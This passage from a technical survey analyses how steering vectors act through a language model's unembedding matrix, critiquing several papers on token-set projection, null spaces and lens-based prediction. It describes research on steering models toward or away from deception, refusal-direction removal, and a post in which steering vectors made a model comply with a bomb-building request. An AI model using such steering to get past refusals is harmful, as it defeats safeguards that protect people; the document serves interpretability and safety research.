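where the $r_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, the $u_i$ are perpendicular patterns of logit changes, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the matrix reads each direction, in descending order. If $v$ has no component along the first $k$ directions, the list of its logit changes has a length of at most $\sigma_{k+1}$ times the length of $v$. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) divides these directions into 20 bands of equal size, from the most strongly read to the "darkest". Its experiments remove the dark bands from a model's internal states to test whether they are only noise, in which case the model should predict text about as well without them.

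Removing a few strong directions from a steering vector doesn't guarantee a small direct effect on the logits, because the unembedding's remaining singular values may still be large. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values drop sharply to almost zero only around the 755th. Guaranteeing almost no direct effect would therefore require removing all but about a dozen directions, which on average contain less than 2 percent of a random vector's squared length.

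| Condition on $v$ | What the direct route can still do |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal to a chosen token set | Change the logit of any other token |
| Orthogonal to "good" minus "bad" | Raise or lower both words together, and change other tokens |
| Orthogonal to the strongest singular directions | Change any token, up to a limit set by the next singular value |
| Same logit change for every token | Nothing, but real vectors meet this condition only approximately |

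### Small cosines and small projections

Researchers sometimes report the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the unembedding rows. A small cosine can go with a large effect, because the logit change also depends on the two lengths:

$$w_t \cdot v = \|w_t\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta.$$

With a row of length 1, a steering vector of length 20 and a cosine of only 0.05, the logit rises by 1. This multiplies the token's odds against any token with an unchanged logit by about 2.7. (The length that counts here is the one after the final normalisation has rescaled the state.)

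Cosines of this size are common by chance. Between random directions in 2,304 dimensions, cosines have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. If Gemma-2-2B's unembedding rows pointed in random directions, a random vector would have a cosine above 0.05 with about 2,000 of the 256,000 tokens. Small cosines therefore don't show that a steering vector has no direct effect on the logits, and cosines above 0.05 with about 2,000 tokens don't show that it was built to promote them. The logit changes are more informative, especially when compared with those from a random vector of the same length.

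Projecting out the unembedding rows of a small set of tokens removes very little of a random vector. If the rows of $k$ tokens are linearly independent, their span captures on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of a random vector in $d$ dimensions. For 50 tokens in 2,304 dimensions, that share is 2.2 percent, and removing it makes the vector about 1 percent shorter. A sentiment vector with 10 percent of its squared length in the span of the rows for 50 praise words would therefore have almost five times the share expected by chance.

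The share of a vector's squared length that the projection removes can differ greatly from the share of the steering effect it removes. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, 15.4 percent of a vector's squared length was enough to keep 96.3 percent of its push towards an answer letter. With a long list of tokens, steering could also weaken simply because the projection shortens the vector. The rows of 1,000 tokens capture 43 percent of a random vector's squared length.

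### What the final normalisation changes

The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate of the steering vector by a learned gain before the readout applies $W_U$. Suppose a token's row of $W_U$ is (1, −1) and the steering vector is (1, 1). Their dot product is zero, but if the gains are 2 and 1, the unembedding receives a multiple of (2, 1) and the token's logit rises. A projection that uses the plain rows would not account for this effect. Multiplying each column of $W_U$ by its gain before projecting corrects the problem. Researchers call this folding the gains into the matrix, and Stolfo and colleagues do it as a standard preparatory step.

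Gupta also accounts for the division by the state's size. For a small steering vector, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the direct change in the logits is

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{1}{r}\,W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{h_L h_L^{\top}}{\|h_L\|^2}\right)v,$$

where $h_L$ is the unsteered final state, $r$ its root mean square and $g$ the list of gains. The bracket removes the part of $v$ that points along $h_L$, because lengthening the state has no effect once the model has normalised it. For any single prompt, then, one direction has no direct effect, namely the final state itself. A fixed steering vector can't use this in general, since the final state varies from prompt to prompt.

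For the same reason, a projection that is exact for one prompt is only approximate for others. Gupta treats the matrix as fixed and proposes comparing the predicted direct effect with the measured one.

Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on the output. These models therefore have an exact null direction whatever the rank of $W_U$, but it is only one of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

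### Directions the readout barely reads

A vector with almost no direct effect on individual tokens can still change the output by making the final state longer. Stolfo and colleagues showed this for a few neurons in the feed-forward part of the last layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons write large vectors into the residual stream, almost entirely along the dozen or so directions that $W_U$ hardly reads. Since no layers follow, any effect these vectors have must come from the readout.

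Stolfo and colleagues tested how these unusual neurons act by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring how much the prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly selected neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for six of the unusual neurons, and in some cases most of it. These neurons therefore act largely by changing the length of the state, which widens or narrows all the gaps between logits together. This change makes the model more or less confident but hardly affects which token ranks first. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B.

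A long enough steering vector could also shrink the gaps between logits. If $W_U$ maps the vector to zero, and the vector is perpendicular to the final state and just as long, every gap would shrink by 29 percent. If the vector were a fifth as long as the final state, the gaps would shrink by only 2 percent.

Later layers read the stream through their own weights, so they may also respond strongly to a direction that $W_U$ barely reads. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider a stricter null space, made up of directions that have no effect on the logits even after passing through the later layers. Normalisation aside, a small $v$ at the steered layer changes the logits by $W_U(I + K)v$, where $K$ describes the later layers' response. If $W_U$ has full column rank, this change is zero only if $Kv = -v$, so the later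 layers must cancel the vector exactly. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that large language models have many such directions, at least approximately, so different steering vectors can have the same effect.

In their experiments, "orthogonal" instead means perpendicular to the steering vector $v$. They added random unit vectors of this kind for five traits in two models and found that the trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. These small differences show that one random addition of this size has little effect on the measured traits. The logits may still change, because a vector perpendicular to $v$ need not lie in either null space.

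### Cosines depend on the coordinates

Another weakness of cosines with unembedding rows is that the softmax output does not determine them, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. If $h$ is the state that the unembedding matrix receives, we can replace every row $w$ with $Bw + b$ and every state $h$ with $B^{-\top}h$, for any invertible matrix $B$ and fixed vector $b$, without changing any probability. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and $b$ adds the same amount to every logit. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions.

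Cosines change under this replacement. A readout row $w = (1, 0)$ and a steering vector $v = (1, 1)$ have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.71. If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold in the states and shrink it tenfold in the rows, $w$ stays the same and $v$ becomes $(1, 10)$. The dot product is still 1, but the cosine falls to 0.10. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws the general distinction. A steering vector is a displacement of the state and a readout row is a function applied to the state, so computing their product requires no choice of geometry, but computing their cosine does. The product $W_U v$, including whether any of its entries is zero, is therefore a better measure of the direct route than a list of cosines.

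A whole transformer has less of this freedom than its softmax because its normalisation steps divide by the ordinary length of the state. Stretching one coordinate tenfold would therefore change what the layers compute. Ordinary length thus matters in the model, but this does not imply that ordinary angles between concepts are meaningful.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the geometry by meaning instead. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as sex and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product that makes the directions of all such concepts perpendicular. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are independent. This leads to

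$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^{\top} C^{-1} b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are differences between unembedding rows and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the rows, counting each token once. The choice isn't unique, since the assumption leaves $d$ numbers free and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience.

With this inner product, the steering vector for a concept with row difference $a$ is $C^{-1}a$, which usually points in a different direction from $a$. It makes the concept's own words more likely and has a dot product of zero with the row difference of every separable concept. Orthogonality to parts of the unembedding is therefore desirable in a steering vector. For example, a sentiment vector should not also push the model from English to French.

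Park and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B by changing the final state. After "Long live the", the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In their plotted examples, it left the balance between "King" and "king" unchanged. They tested only the direct route and state that they did not study intermediate layers.

The evidence that this geometry captures meaning is weaker. Most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues examined were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary dot product also worked to some extent in Llama 2, but not in the first-generation Gemma-2B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", even where it should not. Random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B have a typical cosine of only 0.016, so near-perpendicular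 concepts are unsurprising. Related concepts had larger values, but some of them share words, such as "accept" in "accept–accepts" and "accept–accepted", and a shared word alone would produce some similarity.

A later proposal makes the geometry depend on the prompt. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure the distance between two states by how different their output distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small steering vector at the readout, this comes to about

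$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_{t \sim P}(w_t \cdot v),$$

half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability $P$. This is a natural measure of how close a vector comes to having no direct effect. It ignores a constant added to all logits, and it gives almost no weight to tokens that the model considers nearly impossible. It also means that the same vector can be almost invisible to the readout after one prompt and clearly visible after another.

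The choice of inner product affects token-set projection as well. Whether $w \cdot v_\perp = 0$ holds doesn't depend on it, but many vectors meet that condition, and the inner product determines which of them is closest to $v$. With the ordinary dot product, the projection subtracts a multiple of $w$. With the causal inner product it subtracts a multiple of $C^{-1}w$:

$$v_\perp = v - \frac{w\cdot v}{w^{\top}C^{-1}w}\,C^{-1}w.$$

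Let $w = (1, 1)$ and $v = (2, 0)$, and suppose the rows of the vocabulary have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. The ordinary projection leaves (1, −1), and the causal projection leaves (0.4, −0.4). Neither vector has a direct effect on the token, but the second is less than half as long. In two dimensions the vectors can differ only in length, but in thousands of dimensions they can also differ in direction, so the later layers may respond to them differently. Gupta plans to test both versions, but the manuscript's closed form for a weighted projection does not always give the closest vector.

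## What follows if steering survives, or fails, once the readable part is removed?

Token-set projection turns a steering vector $v$ into a vector $v_\perp$ that has no direct effect on a chosen set of tokens. To use this as a test, an experimenter steers with each vector in turn and compares the scores. Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, summarises the comparison as the share of the effect that remains:

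$$\rho = \frac{\beta(v_\perp) - \beta(0)}{\beta(v) - \beta(0)},$$

where $\beta$ is the benchmark score with the given vector and $\beta(0)$ the score without steering. If the unsteered model scores 40, $v$ raises the score to 80 and $v_\perp$ raises it to 70, then $\rho$ is 0.75. It is tempting to conclude that the later layers produced 75 percent of the effect and the direct route 25 percent, but that doesn't follow.

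The toy model with a residual stream of two numbers shows why. Its steering vector (0.5, 2) directly opened a gap of 1 between the logits of "great" and "dull", and a later layer responded to the second number by widening the gap to 4. Projecting out the two words' rows leaves (0, 2). This removes the direct gap, but the later layer still adds 3, so three quarters of the effect survives. In this case $\rho$, measured on the gap, does equal the later layer's share.

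Now suppose the later layer responds to the first number instead, and again widens the gap by 3. The projection sets that number to zero, so steering has no effect and $\rho$ is 0. Yet the later layer produced three quarters of the original effect.

The same holds for any small steering vector. Let $a$ be the difference between two chosen tokens' unembedding rows, $K$ the later layers' response, and $v_\parallel = v - v_\perp$ the part that the projection removes. Normalisation aside, the projection reduces the change in the two tokens' log-odds by

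$$a\cdot v + a\cdot K v_\parallel.$$

The first term is the direct route, and the second is what the later layers did with the removed part. Gupta derives an equivalent formula, which conflicts with the manuscript's conclusion that $\rho$ measures what share of the effect each route carries.

### What each outcome leaves open

If steering survives, the remaining effect did not need the direct push on the chosen tokens. The vector may still control only word choice. In the toy model, the later layer responded to (0, 2) by writing the preference for "great" back into the stream. A real layer could do the same if the vector encoded that a word of praise is coming soon. Tokens outside the set may also carry the effect. A vector that can no longer directly raise the logit of "wonderful" may still raise that of "delightful", or favour an opening such as "I loved" that leads the unsteered layers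 to a favourable review.

If steering fails, the removed directions may have affected the output through later layers rather than directly through the readout. They may also have had no special role, because the projected vector is shorter and removing any part of similar size might have weakened steering as much.

Four controls deal with some of these possibilities.

| Possible explanation of the result | Control |
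|---|---|
| Steering failed because the vector became shorter | Norm matching: rescale $v_\perp$ to the length of $v$ and steer again |
| Removing any subspace of this size would do the same harm | Random subspaces: project out the rows of equally many random tokens |
| Steering survived through words outside the set | Held-out synonyms: leave some praise words out of the set and measure how far $v_\perp$ still raises them directly |
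| The result is peculiar to one word list | Several token sets, chosen in different ways |

Norm matching also enlarges any direct push on tokens outside the set. If the projection removes 43 percent of the squared length, the experimenter has to multiply what is left by 1.32 to restore the original length. Steering scores can fall when the strength is too high, so comparing the two vectors over a range of strengths is safer than comparing them at one matched length.

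Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions usually takes away less of the vector than removing the praise words' rows. If those rows account for 10 percent of the squared length of $v$, the experimenter can make a fairer comparison by separately removing from $v$ a single direction that has a cosine of 0.32 with it and is otherwise random. This leaves $0.9v$ plus some noise. If removing the praise words' rows weakens steering much more than removing this direction, the rows' directions matter for a reason other than the length they take away.

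Held-out synonyms can show whether the token set was large enough. For example, an experimenter might have 40 praise words and project out the readout rows for 20 of them. If $v_\perp$ has almost no direct effect on the other 20, the projection has probably covered most of the family. If it still raises them strongly, the survival of steering is only weak evidence of an effect beyond the direct readout. Agreement between several token sets is reassuring only if the sets omit different tokens, since they could all omit star ratings.

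None of these controls can show whether the readout or the later layers used the removed directions. To find out, an experimenter would have to supply the removed part to only one of them. The controls also cannot show that a surviving effect concerns a concept. That requires a context in which the concept calls for words other than the favoured ones, such as the sentence about the brother who disagrees with the reviewer.

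### A proposed test for deception

In two nearly identical manuscripts, *Liar, Liar* and *The Depth of Deception Steering*, Gupta proposes the test for vectors that make a model more or less deceptive. Both are single-author manuscripts dated June 2026, which Gupta published on a personal website. Neither reports an experiment, so neither gives a measured value of $\rho$.

The proofs cover the standard linear algebra of the projection. They also cover the split into two routes, but only to first order, for small vectors. *Liar, Liar* adds that inspection of released models confirms that their unembedding matrices have full rank, but it gives no figures. The statistic, the choice of token sets and the predictions are proposals, and both manuscripts leave the details of the experiment to a separate plan.

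The steering vector would be a difference of means between prompts that tell the model to lie convincingly and prompts that tell it to answer honestly. The token set would combine words such as "lie", "trick" and "deceive" with words such as "true", "honest" and "frank". Gupta plans to compute $\rho$ for sets chosen in three ways (by hand, from word statistics and from a trained classifier) and report the standard deviation across them. In the manuscripts, the models to compare are Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the benchmarks are MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy, and Liars' Bench, which was built to evaluate lie detectors.

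If steering works mainly through the direct route, Gupta predicts a small $\rho$ that falls as the token set grows, and poor transfer to other languages and styles. If it works mainly through the later layers, $\rho$ should lie between 0.5 and 1 and stay similar across token sets, paraphrases and translations. Gupta expects real values to fall between the two extremes.

Some of these predictions do little to separate the accounts. A larger token set removes more of any vector, so $\rho$ may fall as the set grows whichever route matters. Gupta also predicts under both accounts that $\rho$ will stay the same when the steering strength changes, but it may change if the score is a percentage. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are honest without steering, and the projected vector always shifts the log-odds of an honest answer half as far as the full vector. At low strength, shifts of 1 and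 0.5 raise the share to 40 and 29 percent, and $\rho$ is 0.45. At high strength, shifts of 6 and 3 raise it to 99 and 83 percent, and $\rho$ is 0.80. The projection halves the shift in both cases, but $\rho$ is higher at high strength because the full vector's score is already close to the maximum.

The choice of words is a more serious weakness. Favourable film reviews contain words of praise, but deceptive answers rarely contain words about deception. A model that deceives a customer writes "The shop is open" when it is closed. A vector could directly raise the logit of "open" or "yes" without directly affecting any word in a list about deception. Steering would then easily survive the projection, and we would learn almost nothing about the route from a high $\rho$. Gupta anticipates part of this problem and plans to report results separately for benchmarks whose answers lie inside and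 outside the token set, along with the direct effect on tokens outside it. It might also help to choose tokens by how much their probability differs between honest and deceptive texts, provided those texts resemble the benchmark's answers.

For a single prompt, a second version of the statistic measures how much steering raises the average log-probability of the honest words relative to the deceptive ones, then divides the increase from $v_\perp$ by the increase from $v$. The softmax denominator cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so this version avoids the problem of changes to other tokens' logits. To first order, any effect of $v_\perp$ on this measure must come from the later layers. But it measures only the model's preference between two lists of words, which is not the same as honesty.

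Gupta likens the projection to LEACE, a 2023 method that removes a labelled concept from a model's states so that no linear classifier can recover it. The projection does not guarantee this, because it removes only the part of the vector that lies in the span of the chosen unembedding rows. $v_\perp$ may still carry information about deception, or about the chosen words themselves, in a form that later layers can use. According to both manuscripts, claims about what the vector represents need further evidence. *Liar, Liar* lists generalisation to new settings, transfer across model sizes and identification of the later components that respond to the vector as evidence still needed.

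There appear to be no independent published results from this test on sentiment, refusal or truthfulness. Gupta cites a 2024 code repository by Hugh van Deventer that develops and evaluates a similar projection for sentiment in Gemma-2-9B, but reports no measurements from it. Arditi and colleagues also used an orthogonal projection in their 2024 work on refusal, but they used it to remove a refusal direction from the model's weights and see whether the model could still refuse. The closest measured result comes from Gao and colleagues, who removed the output-sensitive subspace from their vectors. However, that subspace includes the later layers' response, so their result doesn't isolate the unembedding.

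### How much of the activation space has no effect?

The test starts from one particular steering vector, and others might have steered the model equally well. As Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, an experimenter could add to a small $v$ any direction that changes no logit even after passing through the later layers. Normalisation aside, these directions form the null space of $J = W_U(I+K)$. (Gupta's summary of this argument leaves out the $I$. That would also count directions that the later layers ignore but the readout still receives.)

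Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of this freedom at three depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and concluded that 86 to 94 percent of the activation space has no visible effect on the output. They computed this figure from neither $W_U$ nor $J$, so it need not conflict with an unembedding matrix that reads every direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded the models' states on 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix of those states and counted its singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 in Llama, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 116 to 139 in Qwen, out of 2,048. They treated the remaining directions as inert. But a small singular value means only that the states on these prompts hardly differ along that direction. If the second number in the toy model's state were zero for all 200 reviews, they would have treated the second direction as inert, even though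 adding 2 along it would still widen the gap between "great" and "dull" by 3. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their inert directions coincide with the null space of $J$.

If each of the 200 prompts supplied one state, as the definitions suggest, the states could differ from their average in at most 199 independent directions. At least 95 percent of Llama's dimensions and 90 percent of Qwen's would then have counted as inert, whatever the models compute. The published percentages also don't match the stated formula, which divides the number of inert dimensions by the total. That formula gives about 98.5 percent for Llama and 93 to 94 percent for Qwen. The published values instead equal one minus a fraction, the number of dimensions not counted as inert divided by 1,000.

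This does not contradict the rank of $W_U$, because the rank reflects which directions can affect the readout at all, while the covariance describes how a sample of states is spread out. Even a count based on $J$ could be far below the full rank if it ignored small singular values, since it would then treat weak effects as no effect.

Their measurements of the logits also suggest that much of the space is active. For five traits, they steered with $v$ and then added a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to $v$. The random vector moved the next-token logits 85 to 105 percent as far as $v$ had in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama.

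Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data because they compare this movement with the distance between the logits under $v$ and the logits under a random vector used alone. The ratio of the two distances was between 0.47 and 0.73, and they infer that perpendicular additions change the output less than random vectors do. But replacing $v$ with a random vector changes the state more than adding one does. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector of the same length as $v$ is almost perpendicular to it, so the difference between them is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would therefore be about 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

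Their trait scores fit the idea of equivalent vectors better, though not uniformly. When they tested 50 perpendicular directions per trait, the average difference for sentiment was 0.27 standard deviations in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen, above their 0.2 cutoff for a negligible effect. In a test with different kinds of prompts, differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisier classifiers.

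They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component, the direction along which the recorded states vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so reversing it would have given a cosine of 0.54. If the component and its reverse would both have passed as equivalent to the difference of means, the sentiment score was probably not very sensitive to either. Two vectors that both have little effect will always look equivalent, so the comparison needs to include each vector's effect relative to no steering.

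The theoretical argument holds despite these objections. Some directions affect behaviour much less than others, and behaviour alone can't determine a vector's component along the directions that hardly affect it. No one has measured how many such directions a real model has.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

A search for equivalent vectors gives more direct evidence. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024), a LessWrong post, starts from a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python even when the user asked how to build a bomb. The experimenter added this vector at layer 8 and recorded the average state it produced at layer 16. Gradient descent then found a new layer-8 vector that reproduced this layer-16 state and was orthogonal to the original. The experimenter repeated the search, each time requiring the new vector to be orthogonal to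 all earlier ones.

The model has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. The search produced 1,558 before the vectors shrank towards zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly Python but sometimes languages such as JavaScript. After about the 1,030th, most led to a refusal or to compliance with the harmful request. About 700 vectors gave next-token probabilities very close to those under the original vector, although the experimenter measured this only at the last token of one prompt. The post reports that the behaviour itself carried over to other prompts.

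The new vectors were much longer than the original, about 20 compared with 7. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped producing code and refused as usual, so vectors in these directions could not replace the original at the same length.

The post suggests two explanations. The model might store several copies of common concepts, such as coding, in different directions. Or the search might have found adversarial vectors, which are artificial inputs that produce the target state but never occur in normal use. The vectors' unusual lengths favour the adversarial explanation. The post supports the first explanation by noting that coding had more close matches than two rarer behaviours, answering as an alien species and posing science problems. But after reading more of the outputs, the experimenter reported in the replies that those behaviours also seemed to have about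 800 vectors each. This removes the evidence that common concepts have more copies, and it weakens one of the post's arguments against adversarial vectors, that the number of vectors appeared to depend on the concept.

Another reader proposed in the replies that there is a single true coding direction, and that each vector contains a little of it along with a lot of harmless noise. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share the direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 0.035 with it. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of at most 0.7 along that direction. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component. The proposal is therefore geometrically possible, and it would explain why the shortened vectors failed.

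If this explanation is right, averaging many of the vectors should preserve the shared component and cancel much of the noise, so the average should steer at least as well as a single vector. But the average of the first 20 produced a refusal, and the reader who had proposed the explanation acknowledged the conflict. Another reader pointed out that the average of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the average of 20 vectors of length 20 has a length of only about 4.5. When the experimenter scaled the averages of coding vectors back up, they produced code again. The vectors therefore do combine, but their effect depends on total length in a way that a single shared direction would not explain.

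A third reader attributed the result to the layers in between, which can map perpendicular inputs to similar outputs because they are nonlinear. On a prompt about feeding a cat, the coding vectors led to very similar states at layer 16, and random vectors did not. The search had selected the coding vectors for this similarity, so the finding mainly confirms that the similarity carries over to another prompt and doesn't explain why so many solutions exist.

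One suggestion is that each vector might represent a single token common in code, and that the model then plans its answer around that token. This would make the vectors different word preferences that all happen to lead to code. The replies do not test this. Multiplying each vector by the unembedding matrix would be a start, but a vector at layer 8 could encode an upcoming token in a form that the readout can't yet decode.

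### A failed search for reasoning vectors

In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector at each of layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained a second vector at each layer that had to be perpendicular to the first. Neither of the new vectors matched the original's performance.

This is not a strict replication, because their training rewarded correct answers, while the search for coding vectors aimed at a known internal state, which is an easier target for gradient descent. The model and the behaviour also differed. Two failed attempts can't show that no equivalent vector exists, but they do show that we can't assume there are many equally good perpendicular vectors.

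The same experiments did produce dissimilar vectors with similar accuracy when the vectors were trained at different layers. For example, by layer 26, the change caused by the layer-14 vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the vector trained at layer 26.

### What the surviving part can mean

Vectors with the same effect can give different values of $\rho$, which is a problem for the projection test. In the toy model, the later layer adds three quarters of the second number to the first. The following three vectors all widen the gap between "great" and "dull" by 4.

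| Steering vector | Gap from the direct route | Gap from the later layer | Share that survives projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| (0.5, 2) | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| (0, 2.67) | 0 | 4 | 100% |

A benchmark that scores only these two words could not distinguish the vectors, yet the test would give every possible verdict across them. The value of $\rho$ describes the chosen vector and doesn't show how the model represents sentiment, or which route it uses to write a favourable review without steering.

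Small choices, such as the format of the training prompts in Braun and colleagues' experiments, can change a vector's direction with little effect on its average score, and each resulting vector could have a different $\rho$. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test on several vectors for the same behaviour, as well as with several token sets. If $\rho$ varies widely between vectors that steer equally well, its value reflects how the experimenter built them.

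The coding vectors also show that it may be easy to find some vector that steers without the direct route. A search that still succeeds under hundreds of orthogonality constraints could probably also find a vector orthogonal to the unembedding rows of 50 tokens. This would show that later layers can produce the behaviour from an artificial input. A test on a difference of means, which no one optimised to pass, is more informative if the vector keeps its effect after projection without being lengthened. Even then, an experimenter who calls the surviving part "honesty" or "sentiment" is choosing a name for one of possibly many equivalent vectors, some of which may never occur in the model's normal states.

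## Can the unembedding tell in advance where steering will work?

Testing a steering vector with token-set projection requires running the steered model on a whole benchmark several times. Applying the output readout to the model's unsteered states, or to the vector itself, takes far less work. If these readings predicted which vectors work and at which layer, they would save much trial and error. They would also be evidence that steering depends on how well a vector lines up with the unembedding matrix.

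Two studies from April 2026 disagree about whether it can. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa reports that the logit lens predicts which concepts a vector can steer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf reports vectors that steer a model to the right answer even though the logit lens doesn't find that answer at any layer. Both built their vectors from differences of means and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But Billa's vectors push towards one fixed word, while Nadaf's make the model perform a task whose answer changes with the prompt.

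### Reading the answer layer by layer

Billa starts from prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," and "Thursday". The measure is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first at layer $l$:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{i : \arg\max_t\,[W_U N(h_l^{(i)})]_t = t_i\big\},$$

where $t_i$ is the right answer to prompt $i$ and $N$ in front of the bracket is the final normalisation, as before. In Gemma-2-2B, whose layers Billa numbers from 0 to 25, the share was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt. It rose steeply between layers 18 and 24 and peaked at between 28 percent (geography) and 71 percent (sequences).

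Billa picked one answer, such as "November", and subtracted the average state on prompts with other answers from the average state on prompts with that answer. Billa then added this difference to the states on the other prompts at the same layer. The steering effect is the resulting increase in the probability of "November". Across the 26 layers, the rank correlation between the lens reading and the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five kinds of prompt.

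Depth could explain much of this, because both quantities are larger near the end of the model. The correlation was 0.78 with all layers and prompt types pooled, and 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first is a rank correlation and the second an ordinary partial correlation. The control also removes only a linear trend, so two curves that stay flat for most of the model and then rise together would still correlate.

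It is more useful to predict which concepts can be steered at all. Billa first compared prompt types that differed in format and number of answers, and found almost no relationship between lens readings and steering effects (0.18). Billa then built 25 prompt families with the same structure. Each has two one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", and most have 176 prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between a family's highest lens reading and its largest steering effect, with the number of families in brackets.

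| Model | All families | Families with a peak reading above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

In many families, the lens reading and the steering effect are both near zero, which raises the correlation in the first column. Without these families, the correlation is still strong in three models and moderate in the other two, though the samples are small.

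The choice of scale may also favor families with a high lens reading, because the same push raises a word's probability more if the word is already fairly likely. A family can have a high reading only if the model tends to write one of the two answers after these prompts. Measuring the effect in log-odds would remove this advantage.

A model's accuracy without steering might predict steering effects as well as the lens does. The lens reading closely followed accuracy in Gemma-2-2B. It found the answer 47 to 95 percent of the time on prompts the model answered correctly, and at most 17 percent of the time on the others. Nadaf found that a model's accuracy without steering correlates at 0.72 to 0.87 with its accuracy under steering. Billa doesn't compare the lens with accuracy without steering. Lens readings from Gemma-2-2B also predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B at 0.88, almost as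 well as Llama's own readings did. This could be because the two models have similar geometry, or because the prompts elicit the answer words from any competent model.

### Reading the vector itself

Billa also applied the readout to the steering vectors. Each vector's score for its target word correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.78 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.84 in Pythia-2.8B. This score comes closer to measuring the direct route than scores from the unsteered states do, but it predicts the effect somewhat less well.

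Individual families show what it adds. The vector for "solid" or "liquid" ranked its target first among Gemma's 256,000 tokens and raised its probability by 0.15. The vector for odd and even numbers ranked its target only 15,198th, and it raised the probability by less than 0.01 although the lens reading for that family was a respectable 27 percent. (The figures for gender are inconsistent. Billa's discussion gives a negligible effect of 0.012 and blames a high starting probability, but the full results list 0.151, one of the largest effects of all.)

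Billa explains the correlations by treating the readout as roughly additive, so that the reading of $h_l + v$ is about the reading of $h_l$ plus the reading of $v$. This ignores how later layers respond to the vector. That matters little at layers 22 to 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where most of the best results occurred, because at most three layers remain. One vector, built from prompts about Paris and prompts about London, had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

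The explanation is less certain at middle layers. Billa concludes that a difference of means fails there because the concept is present but not aligned with the unembedding. A separate classifier could tell the two groups of prompts apart with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers did nothing. But Billa seems to have added each difference at its original length, and a longer vector might have worked.

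Billa acknowledges that refusal in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model is an exception, since steering worked at the middle layer. For that demonstration, Billa replaced the lens reading with a measure of how well the vector separates harmful from harmless prompts, so the result isn't evidence that the unembedding predicts refusal steering.

### Choosing features by what they promote

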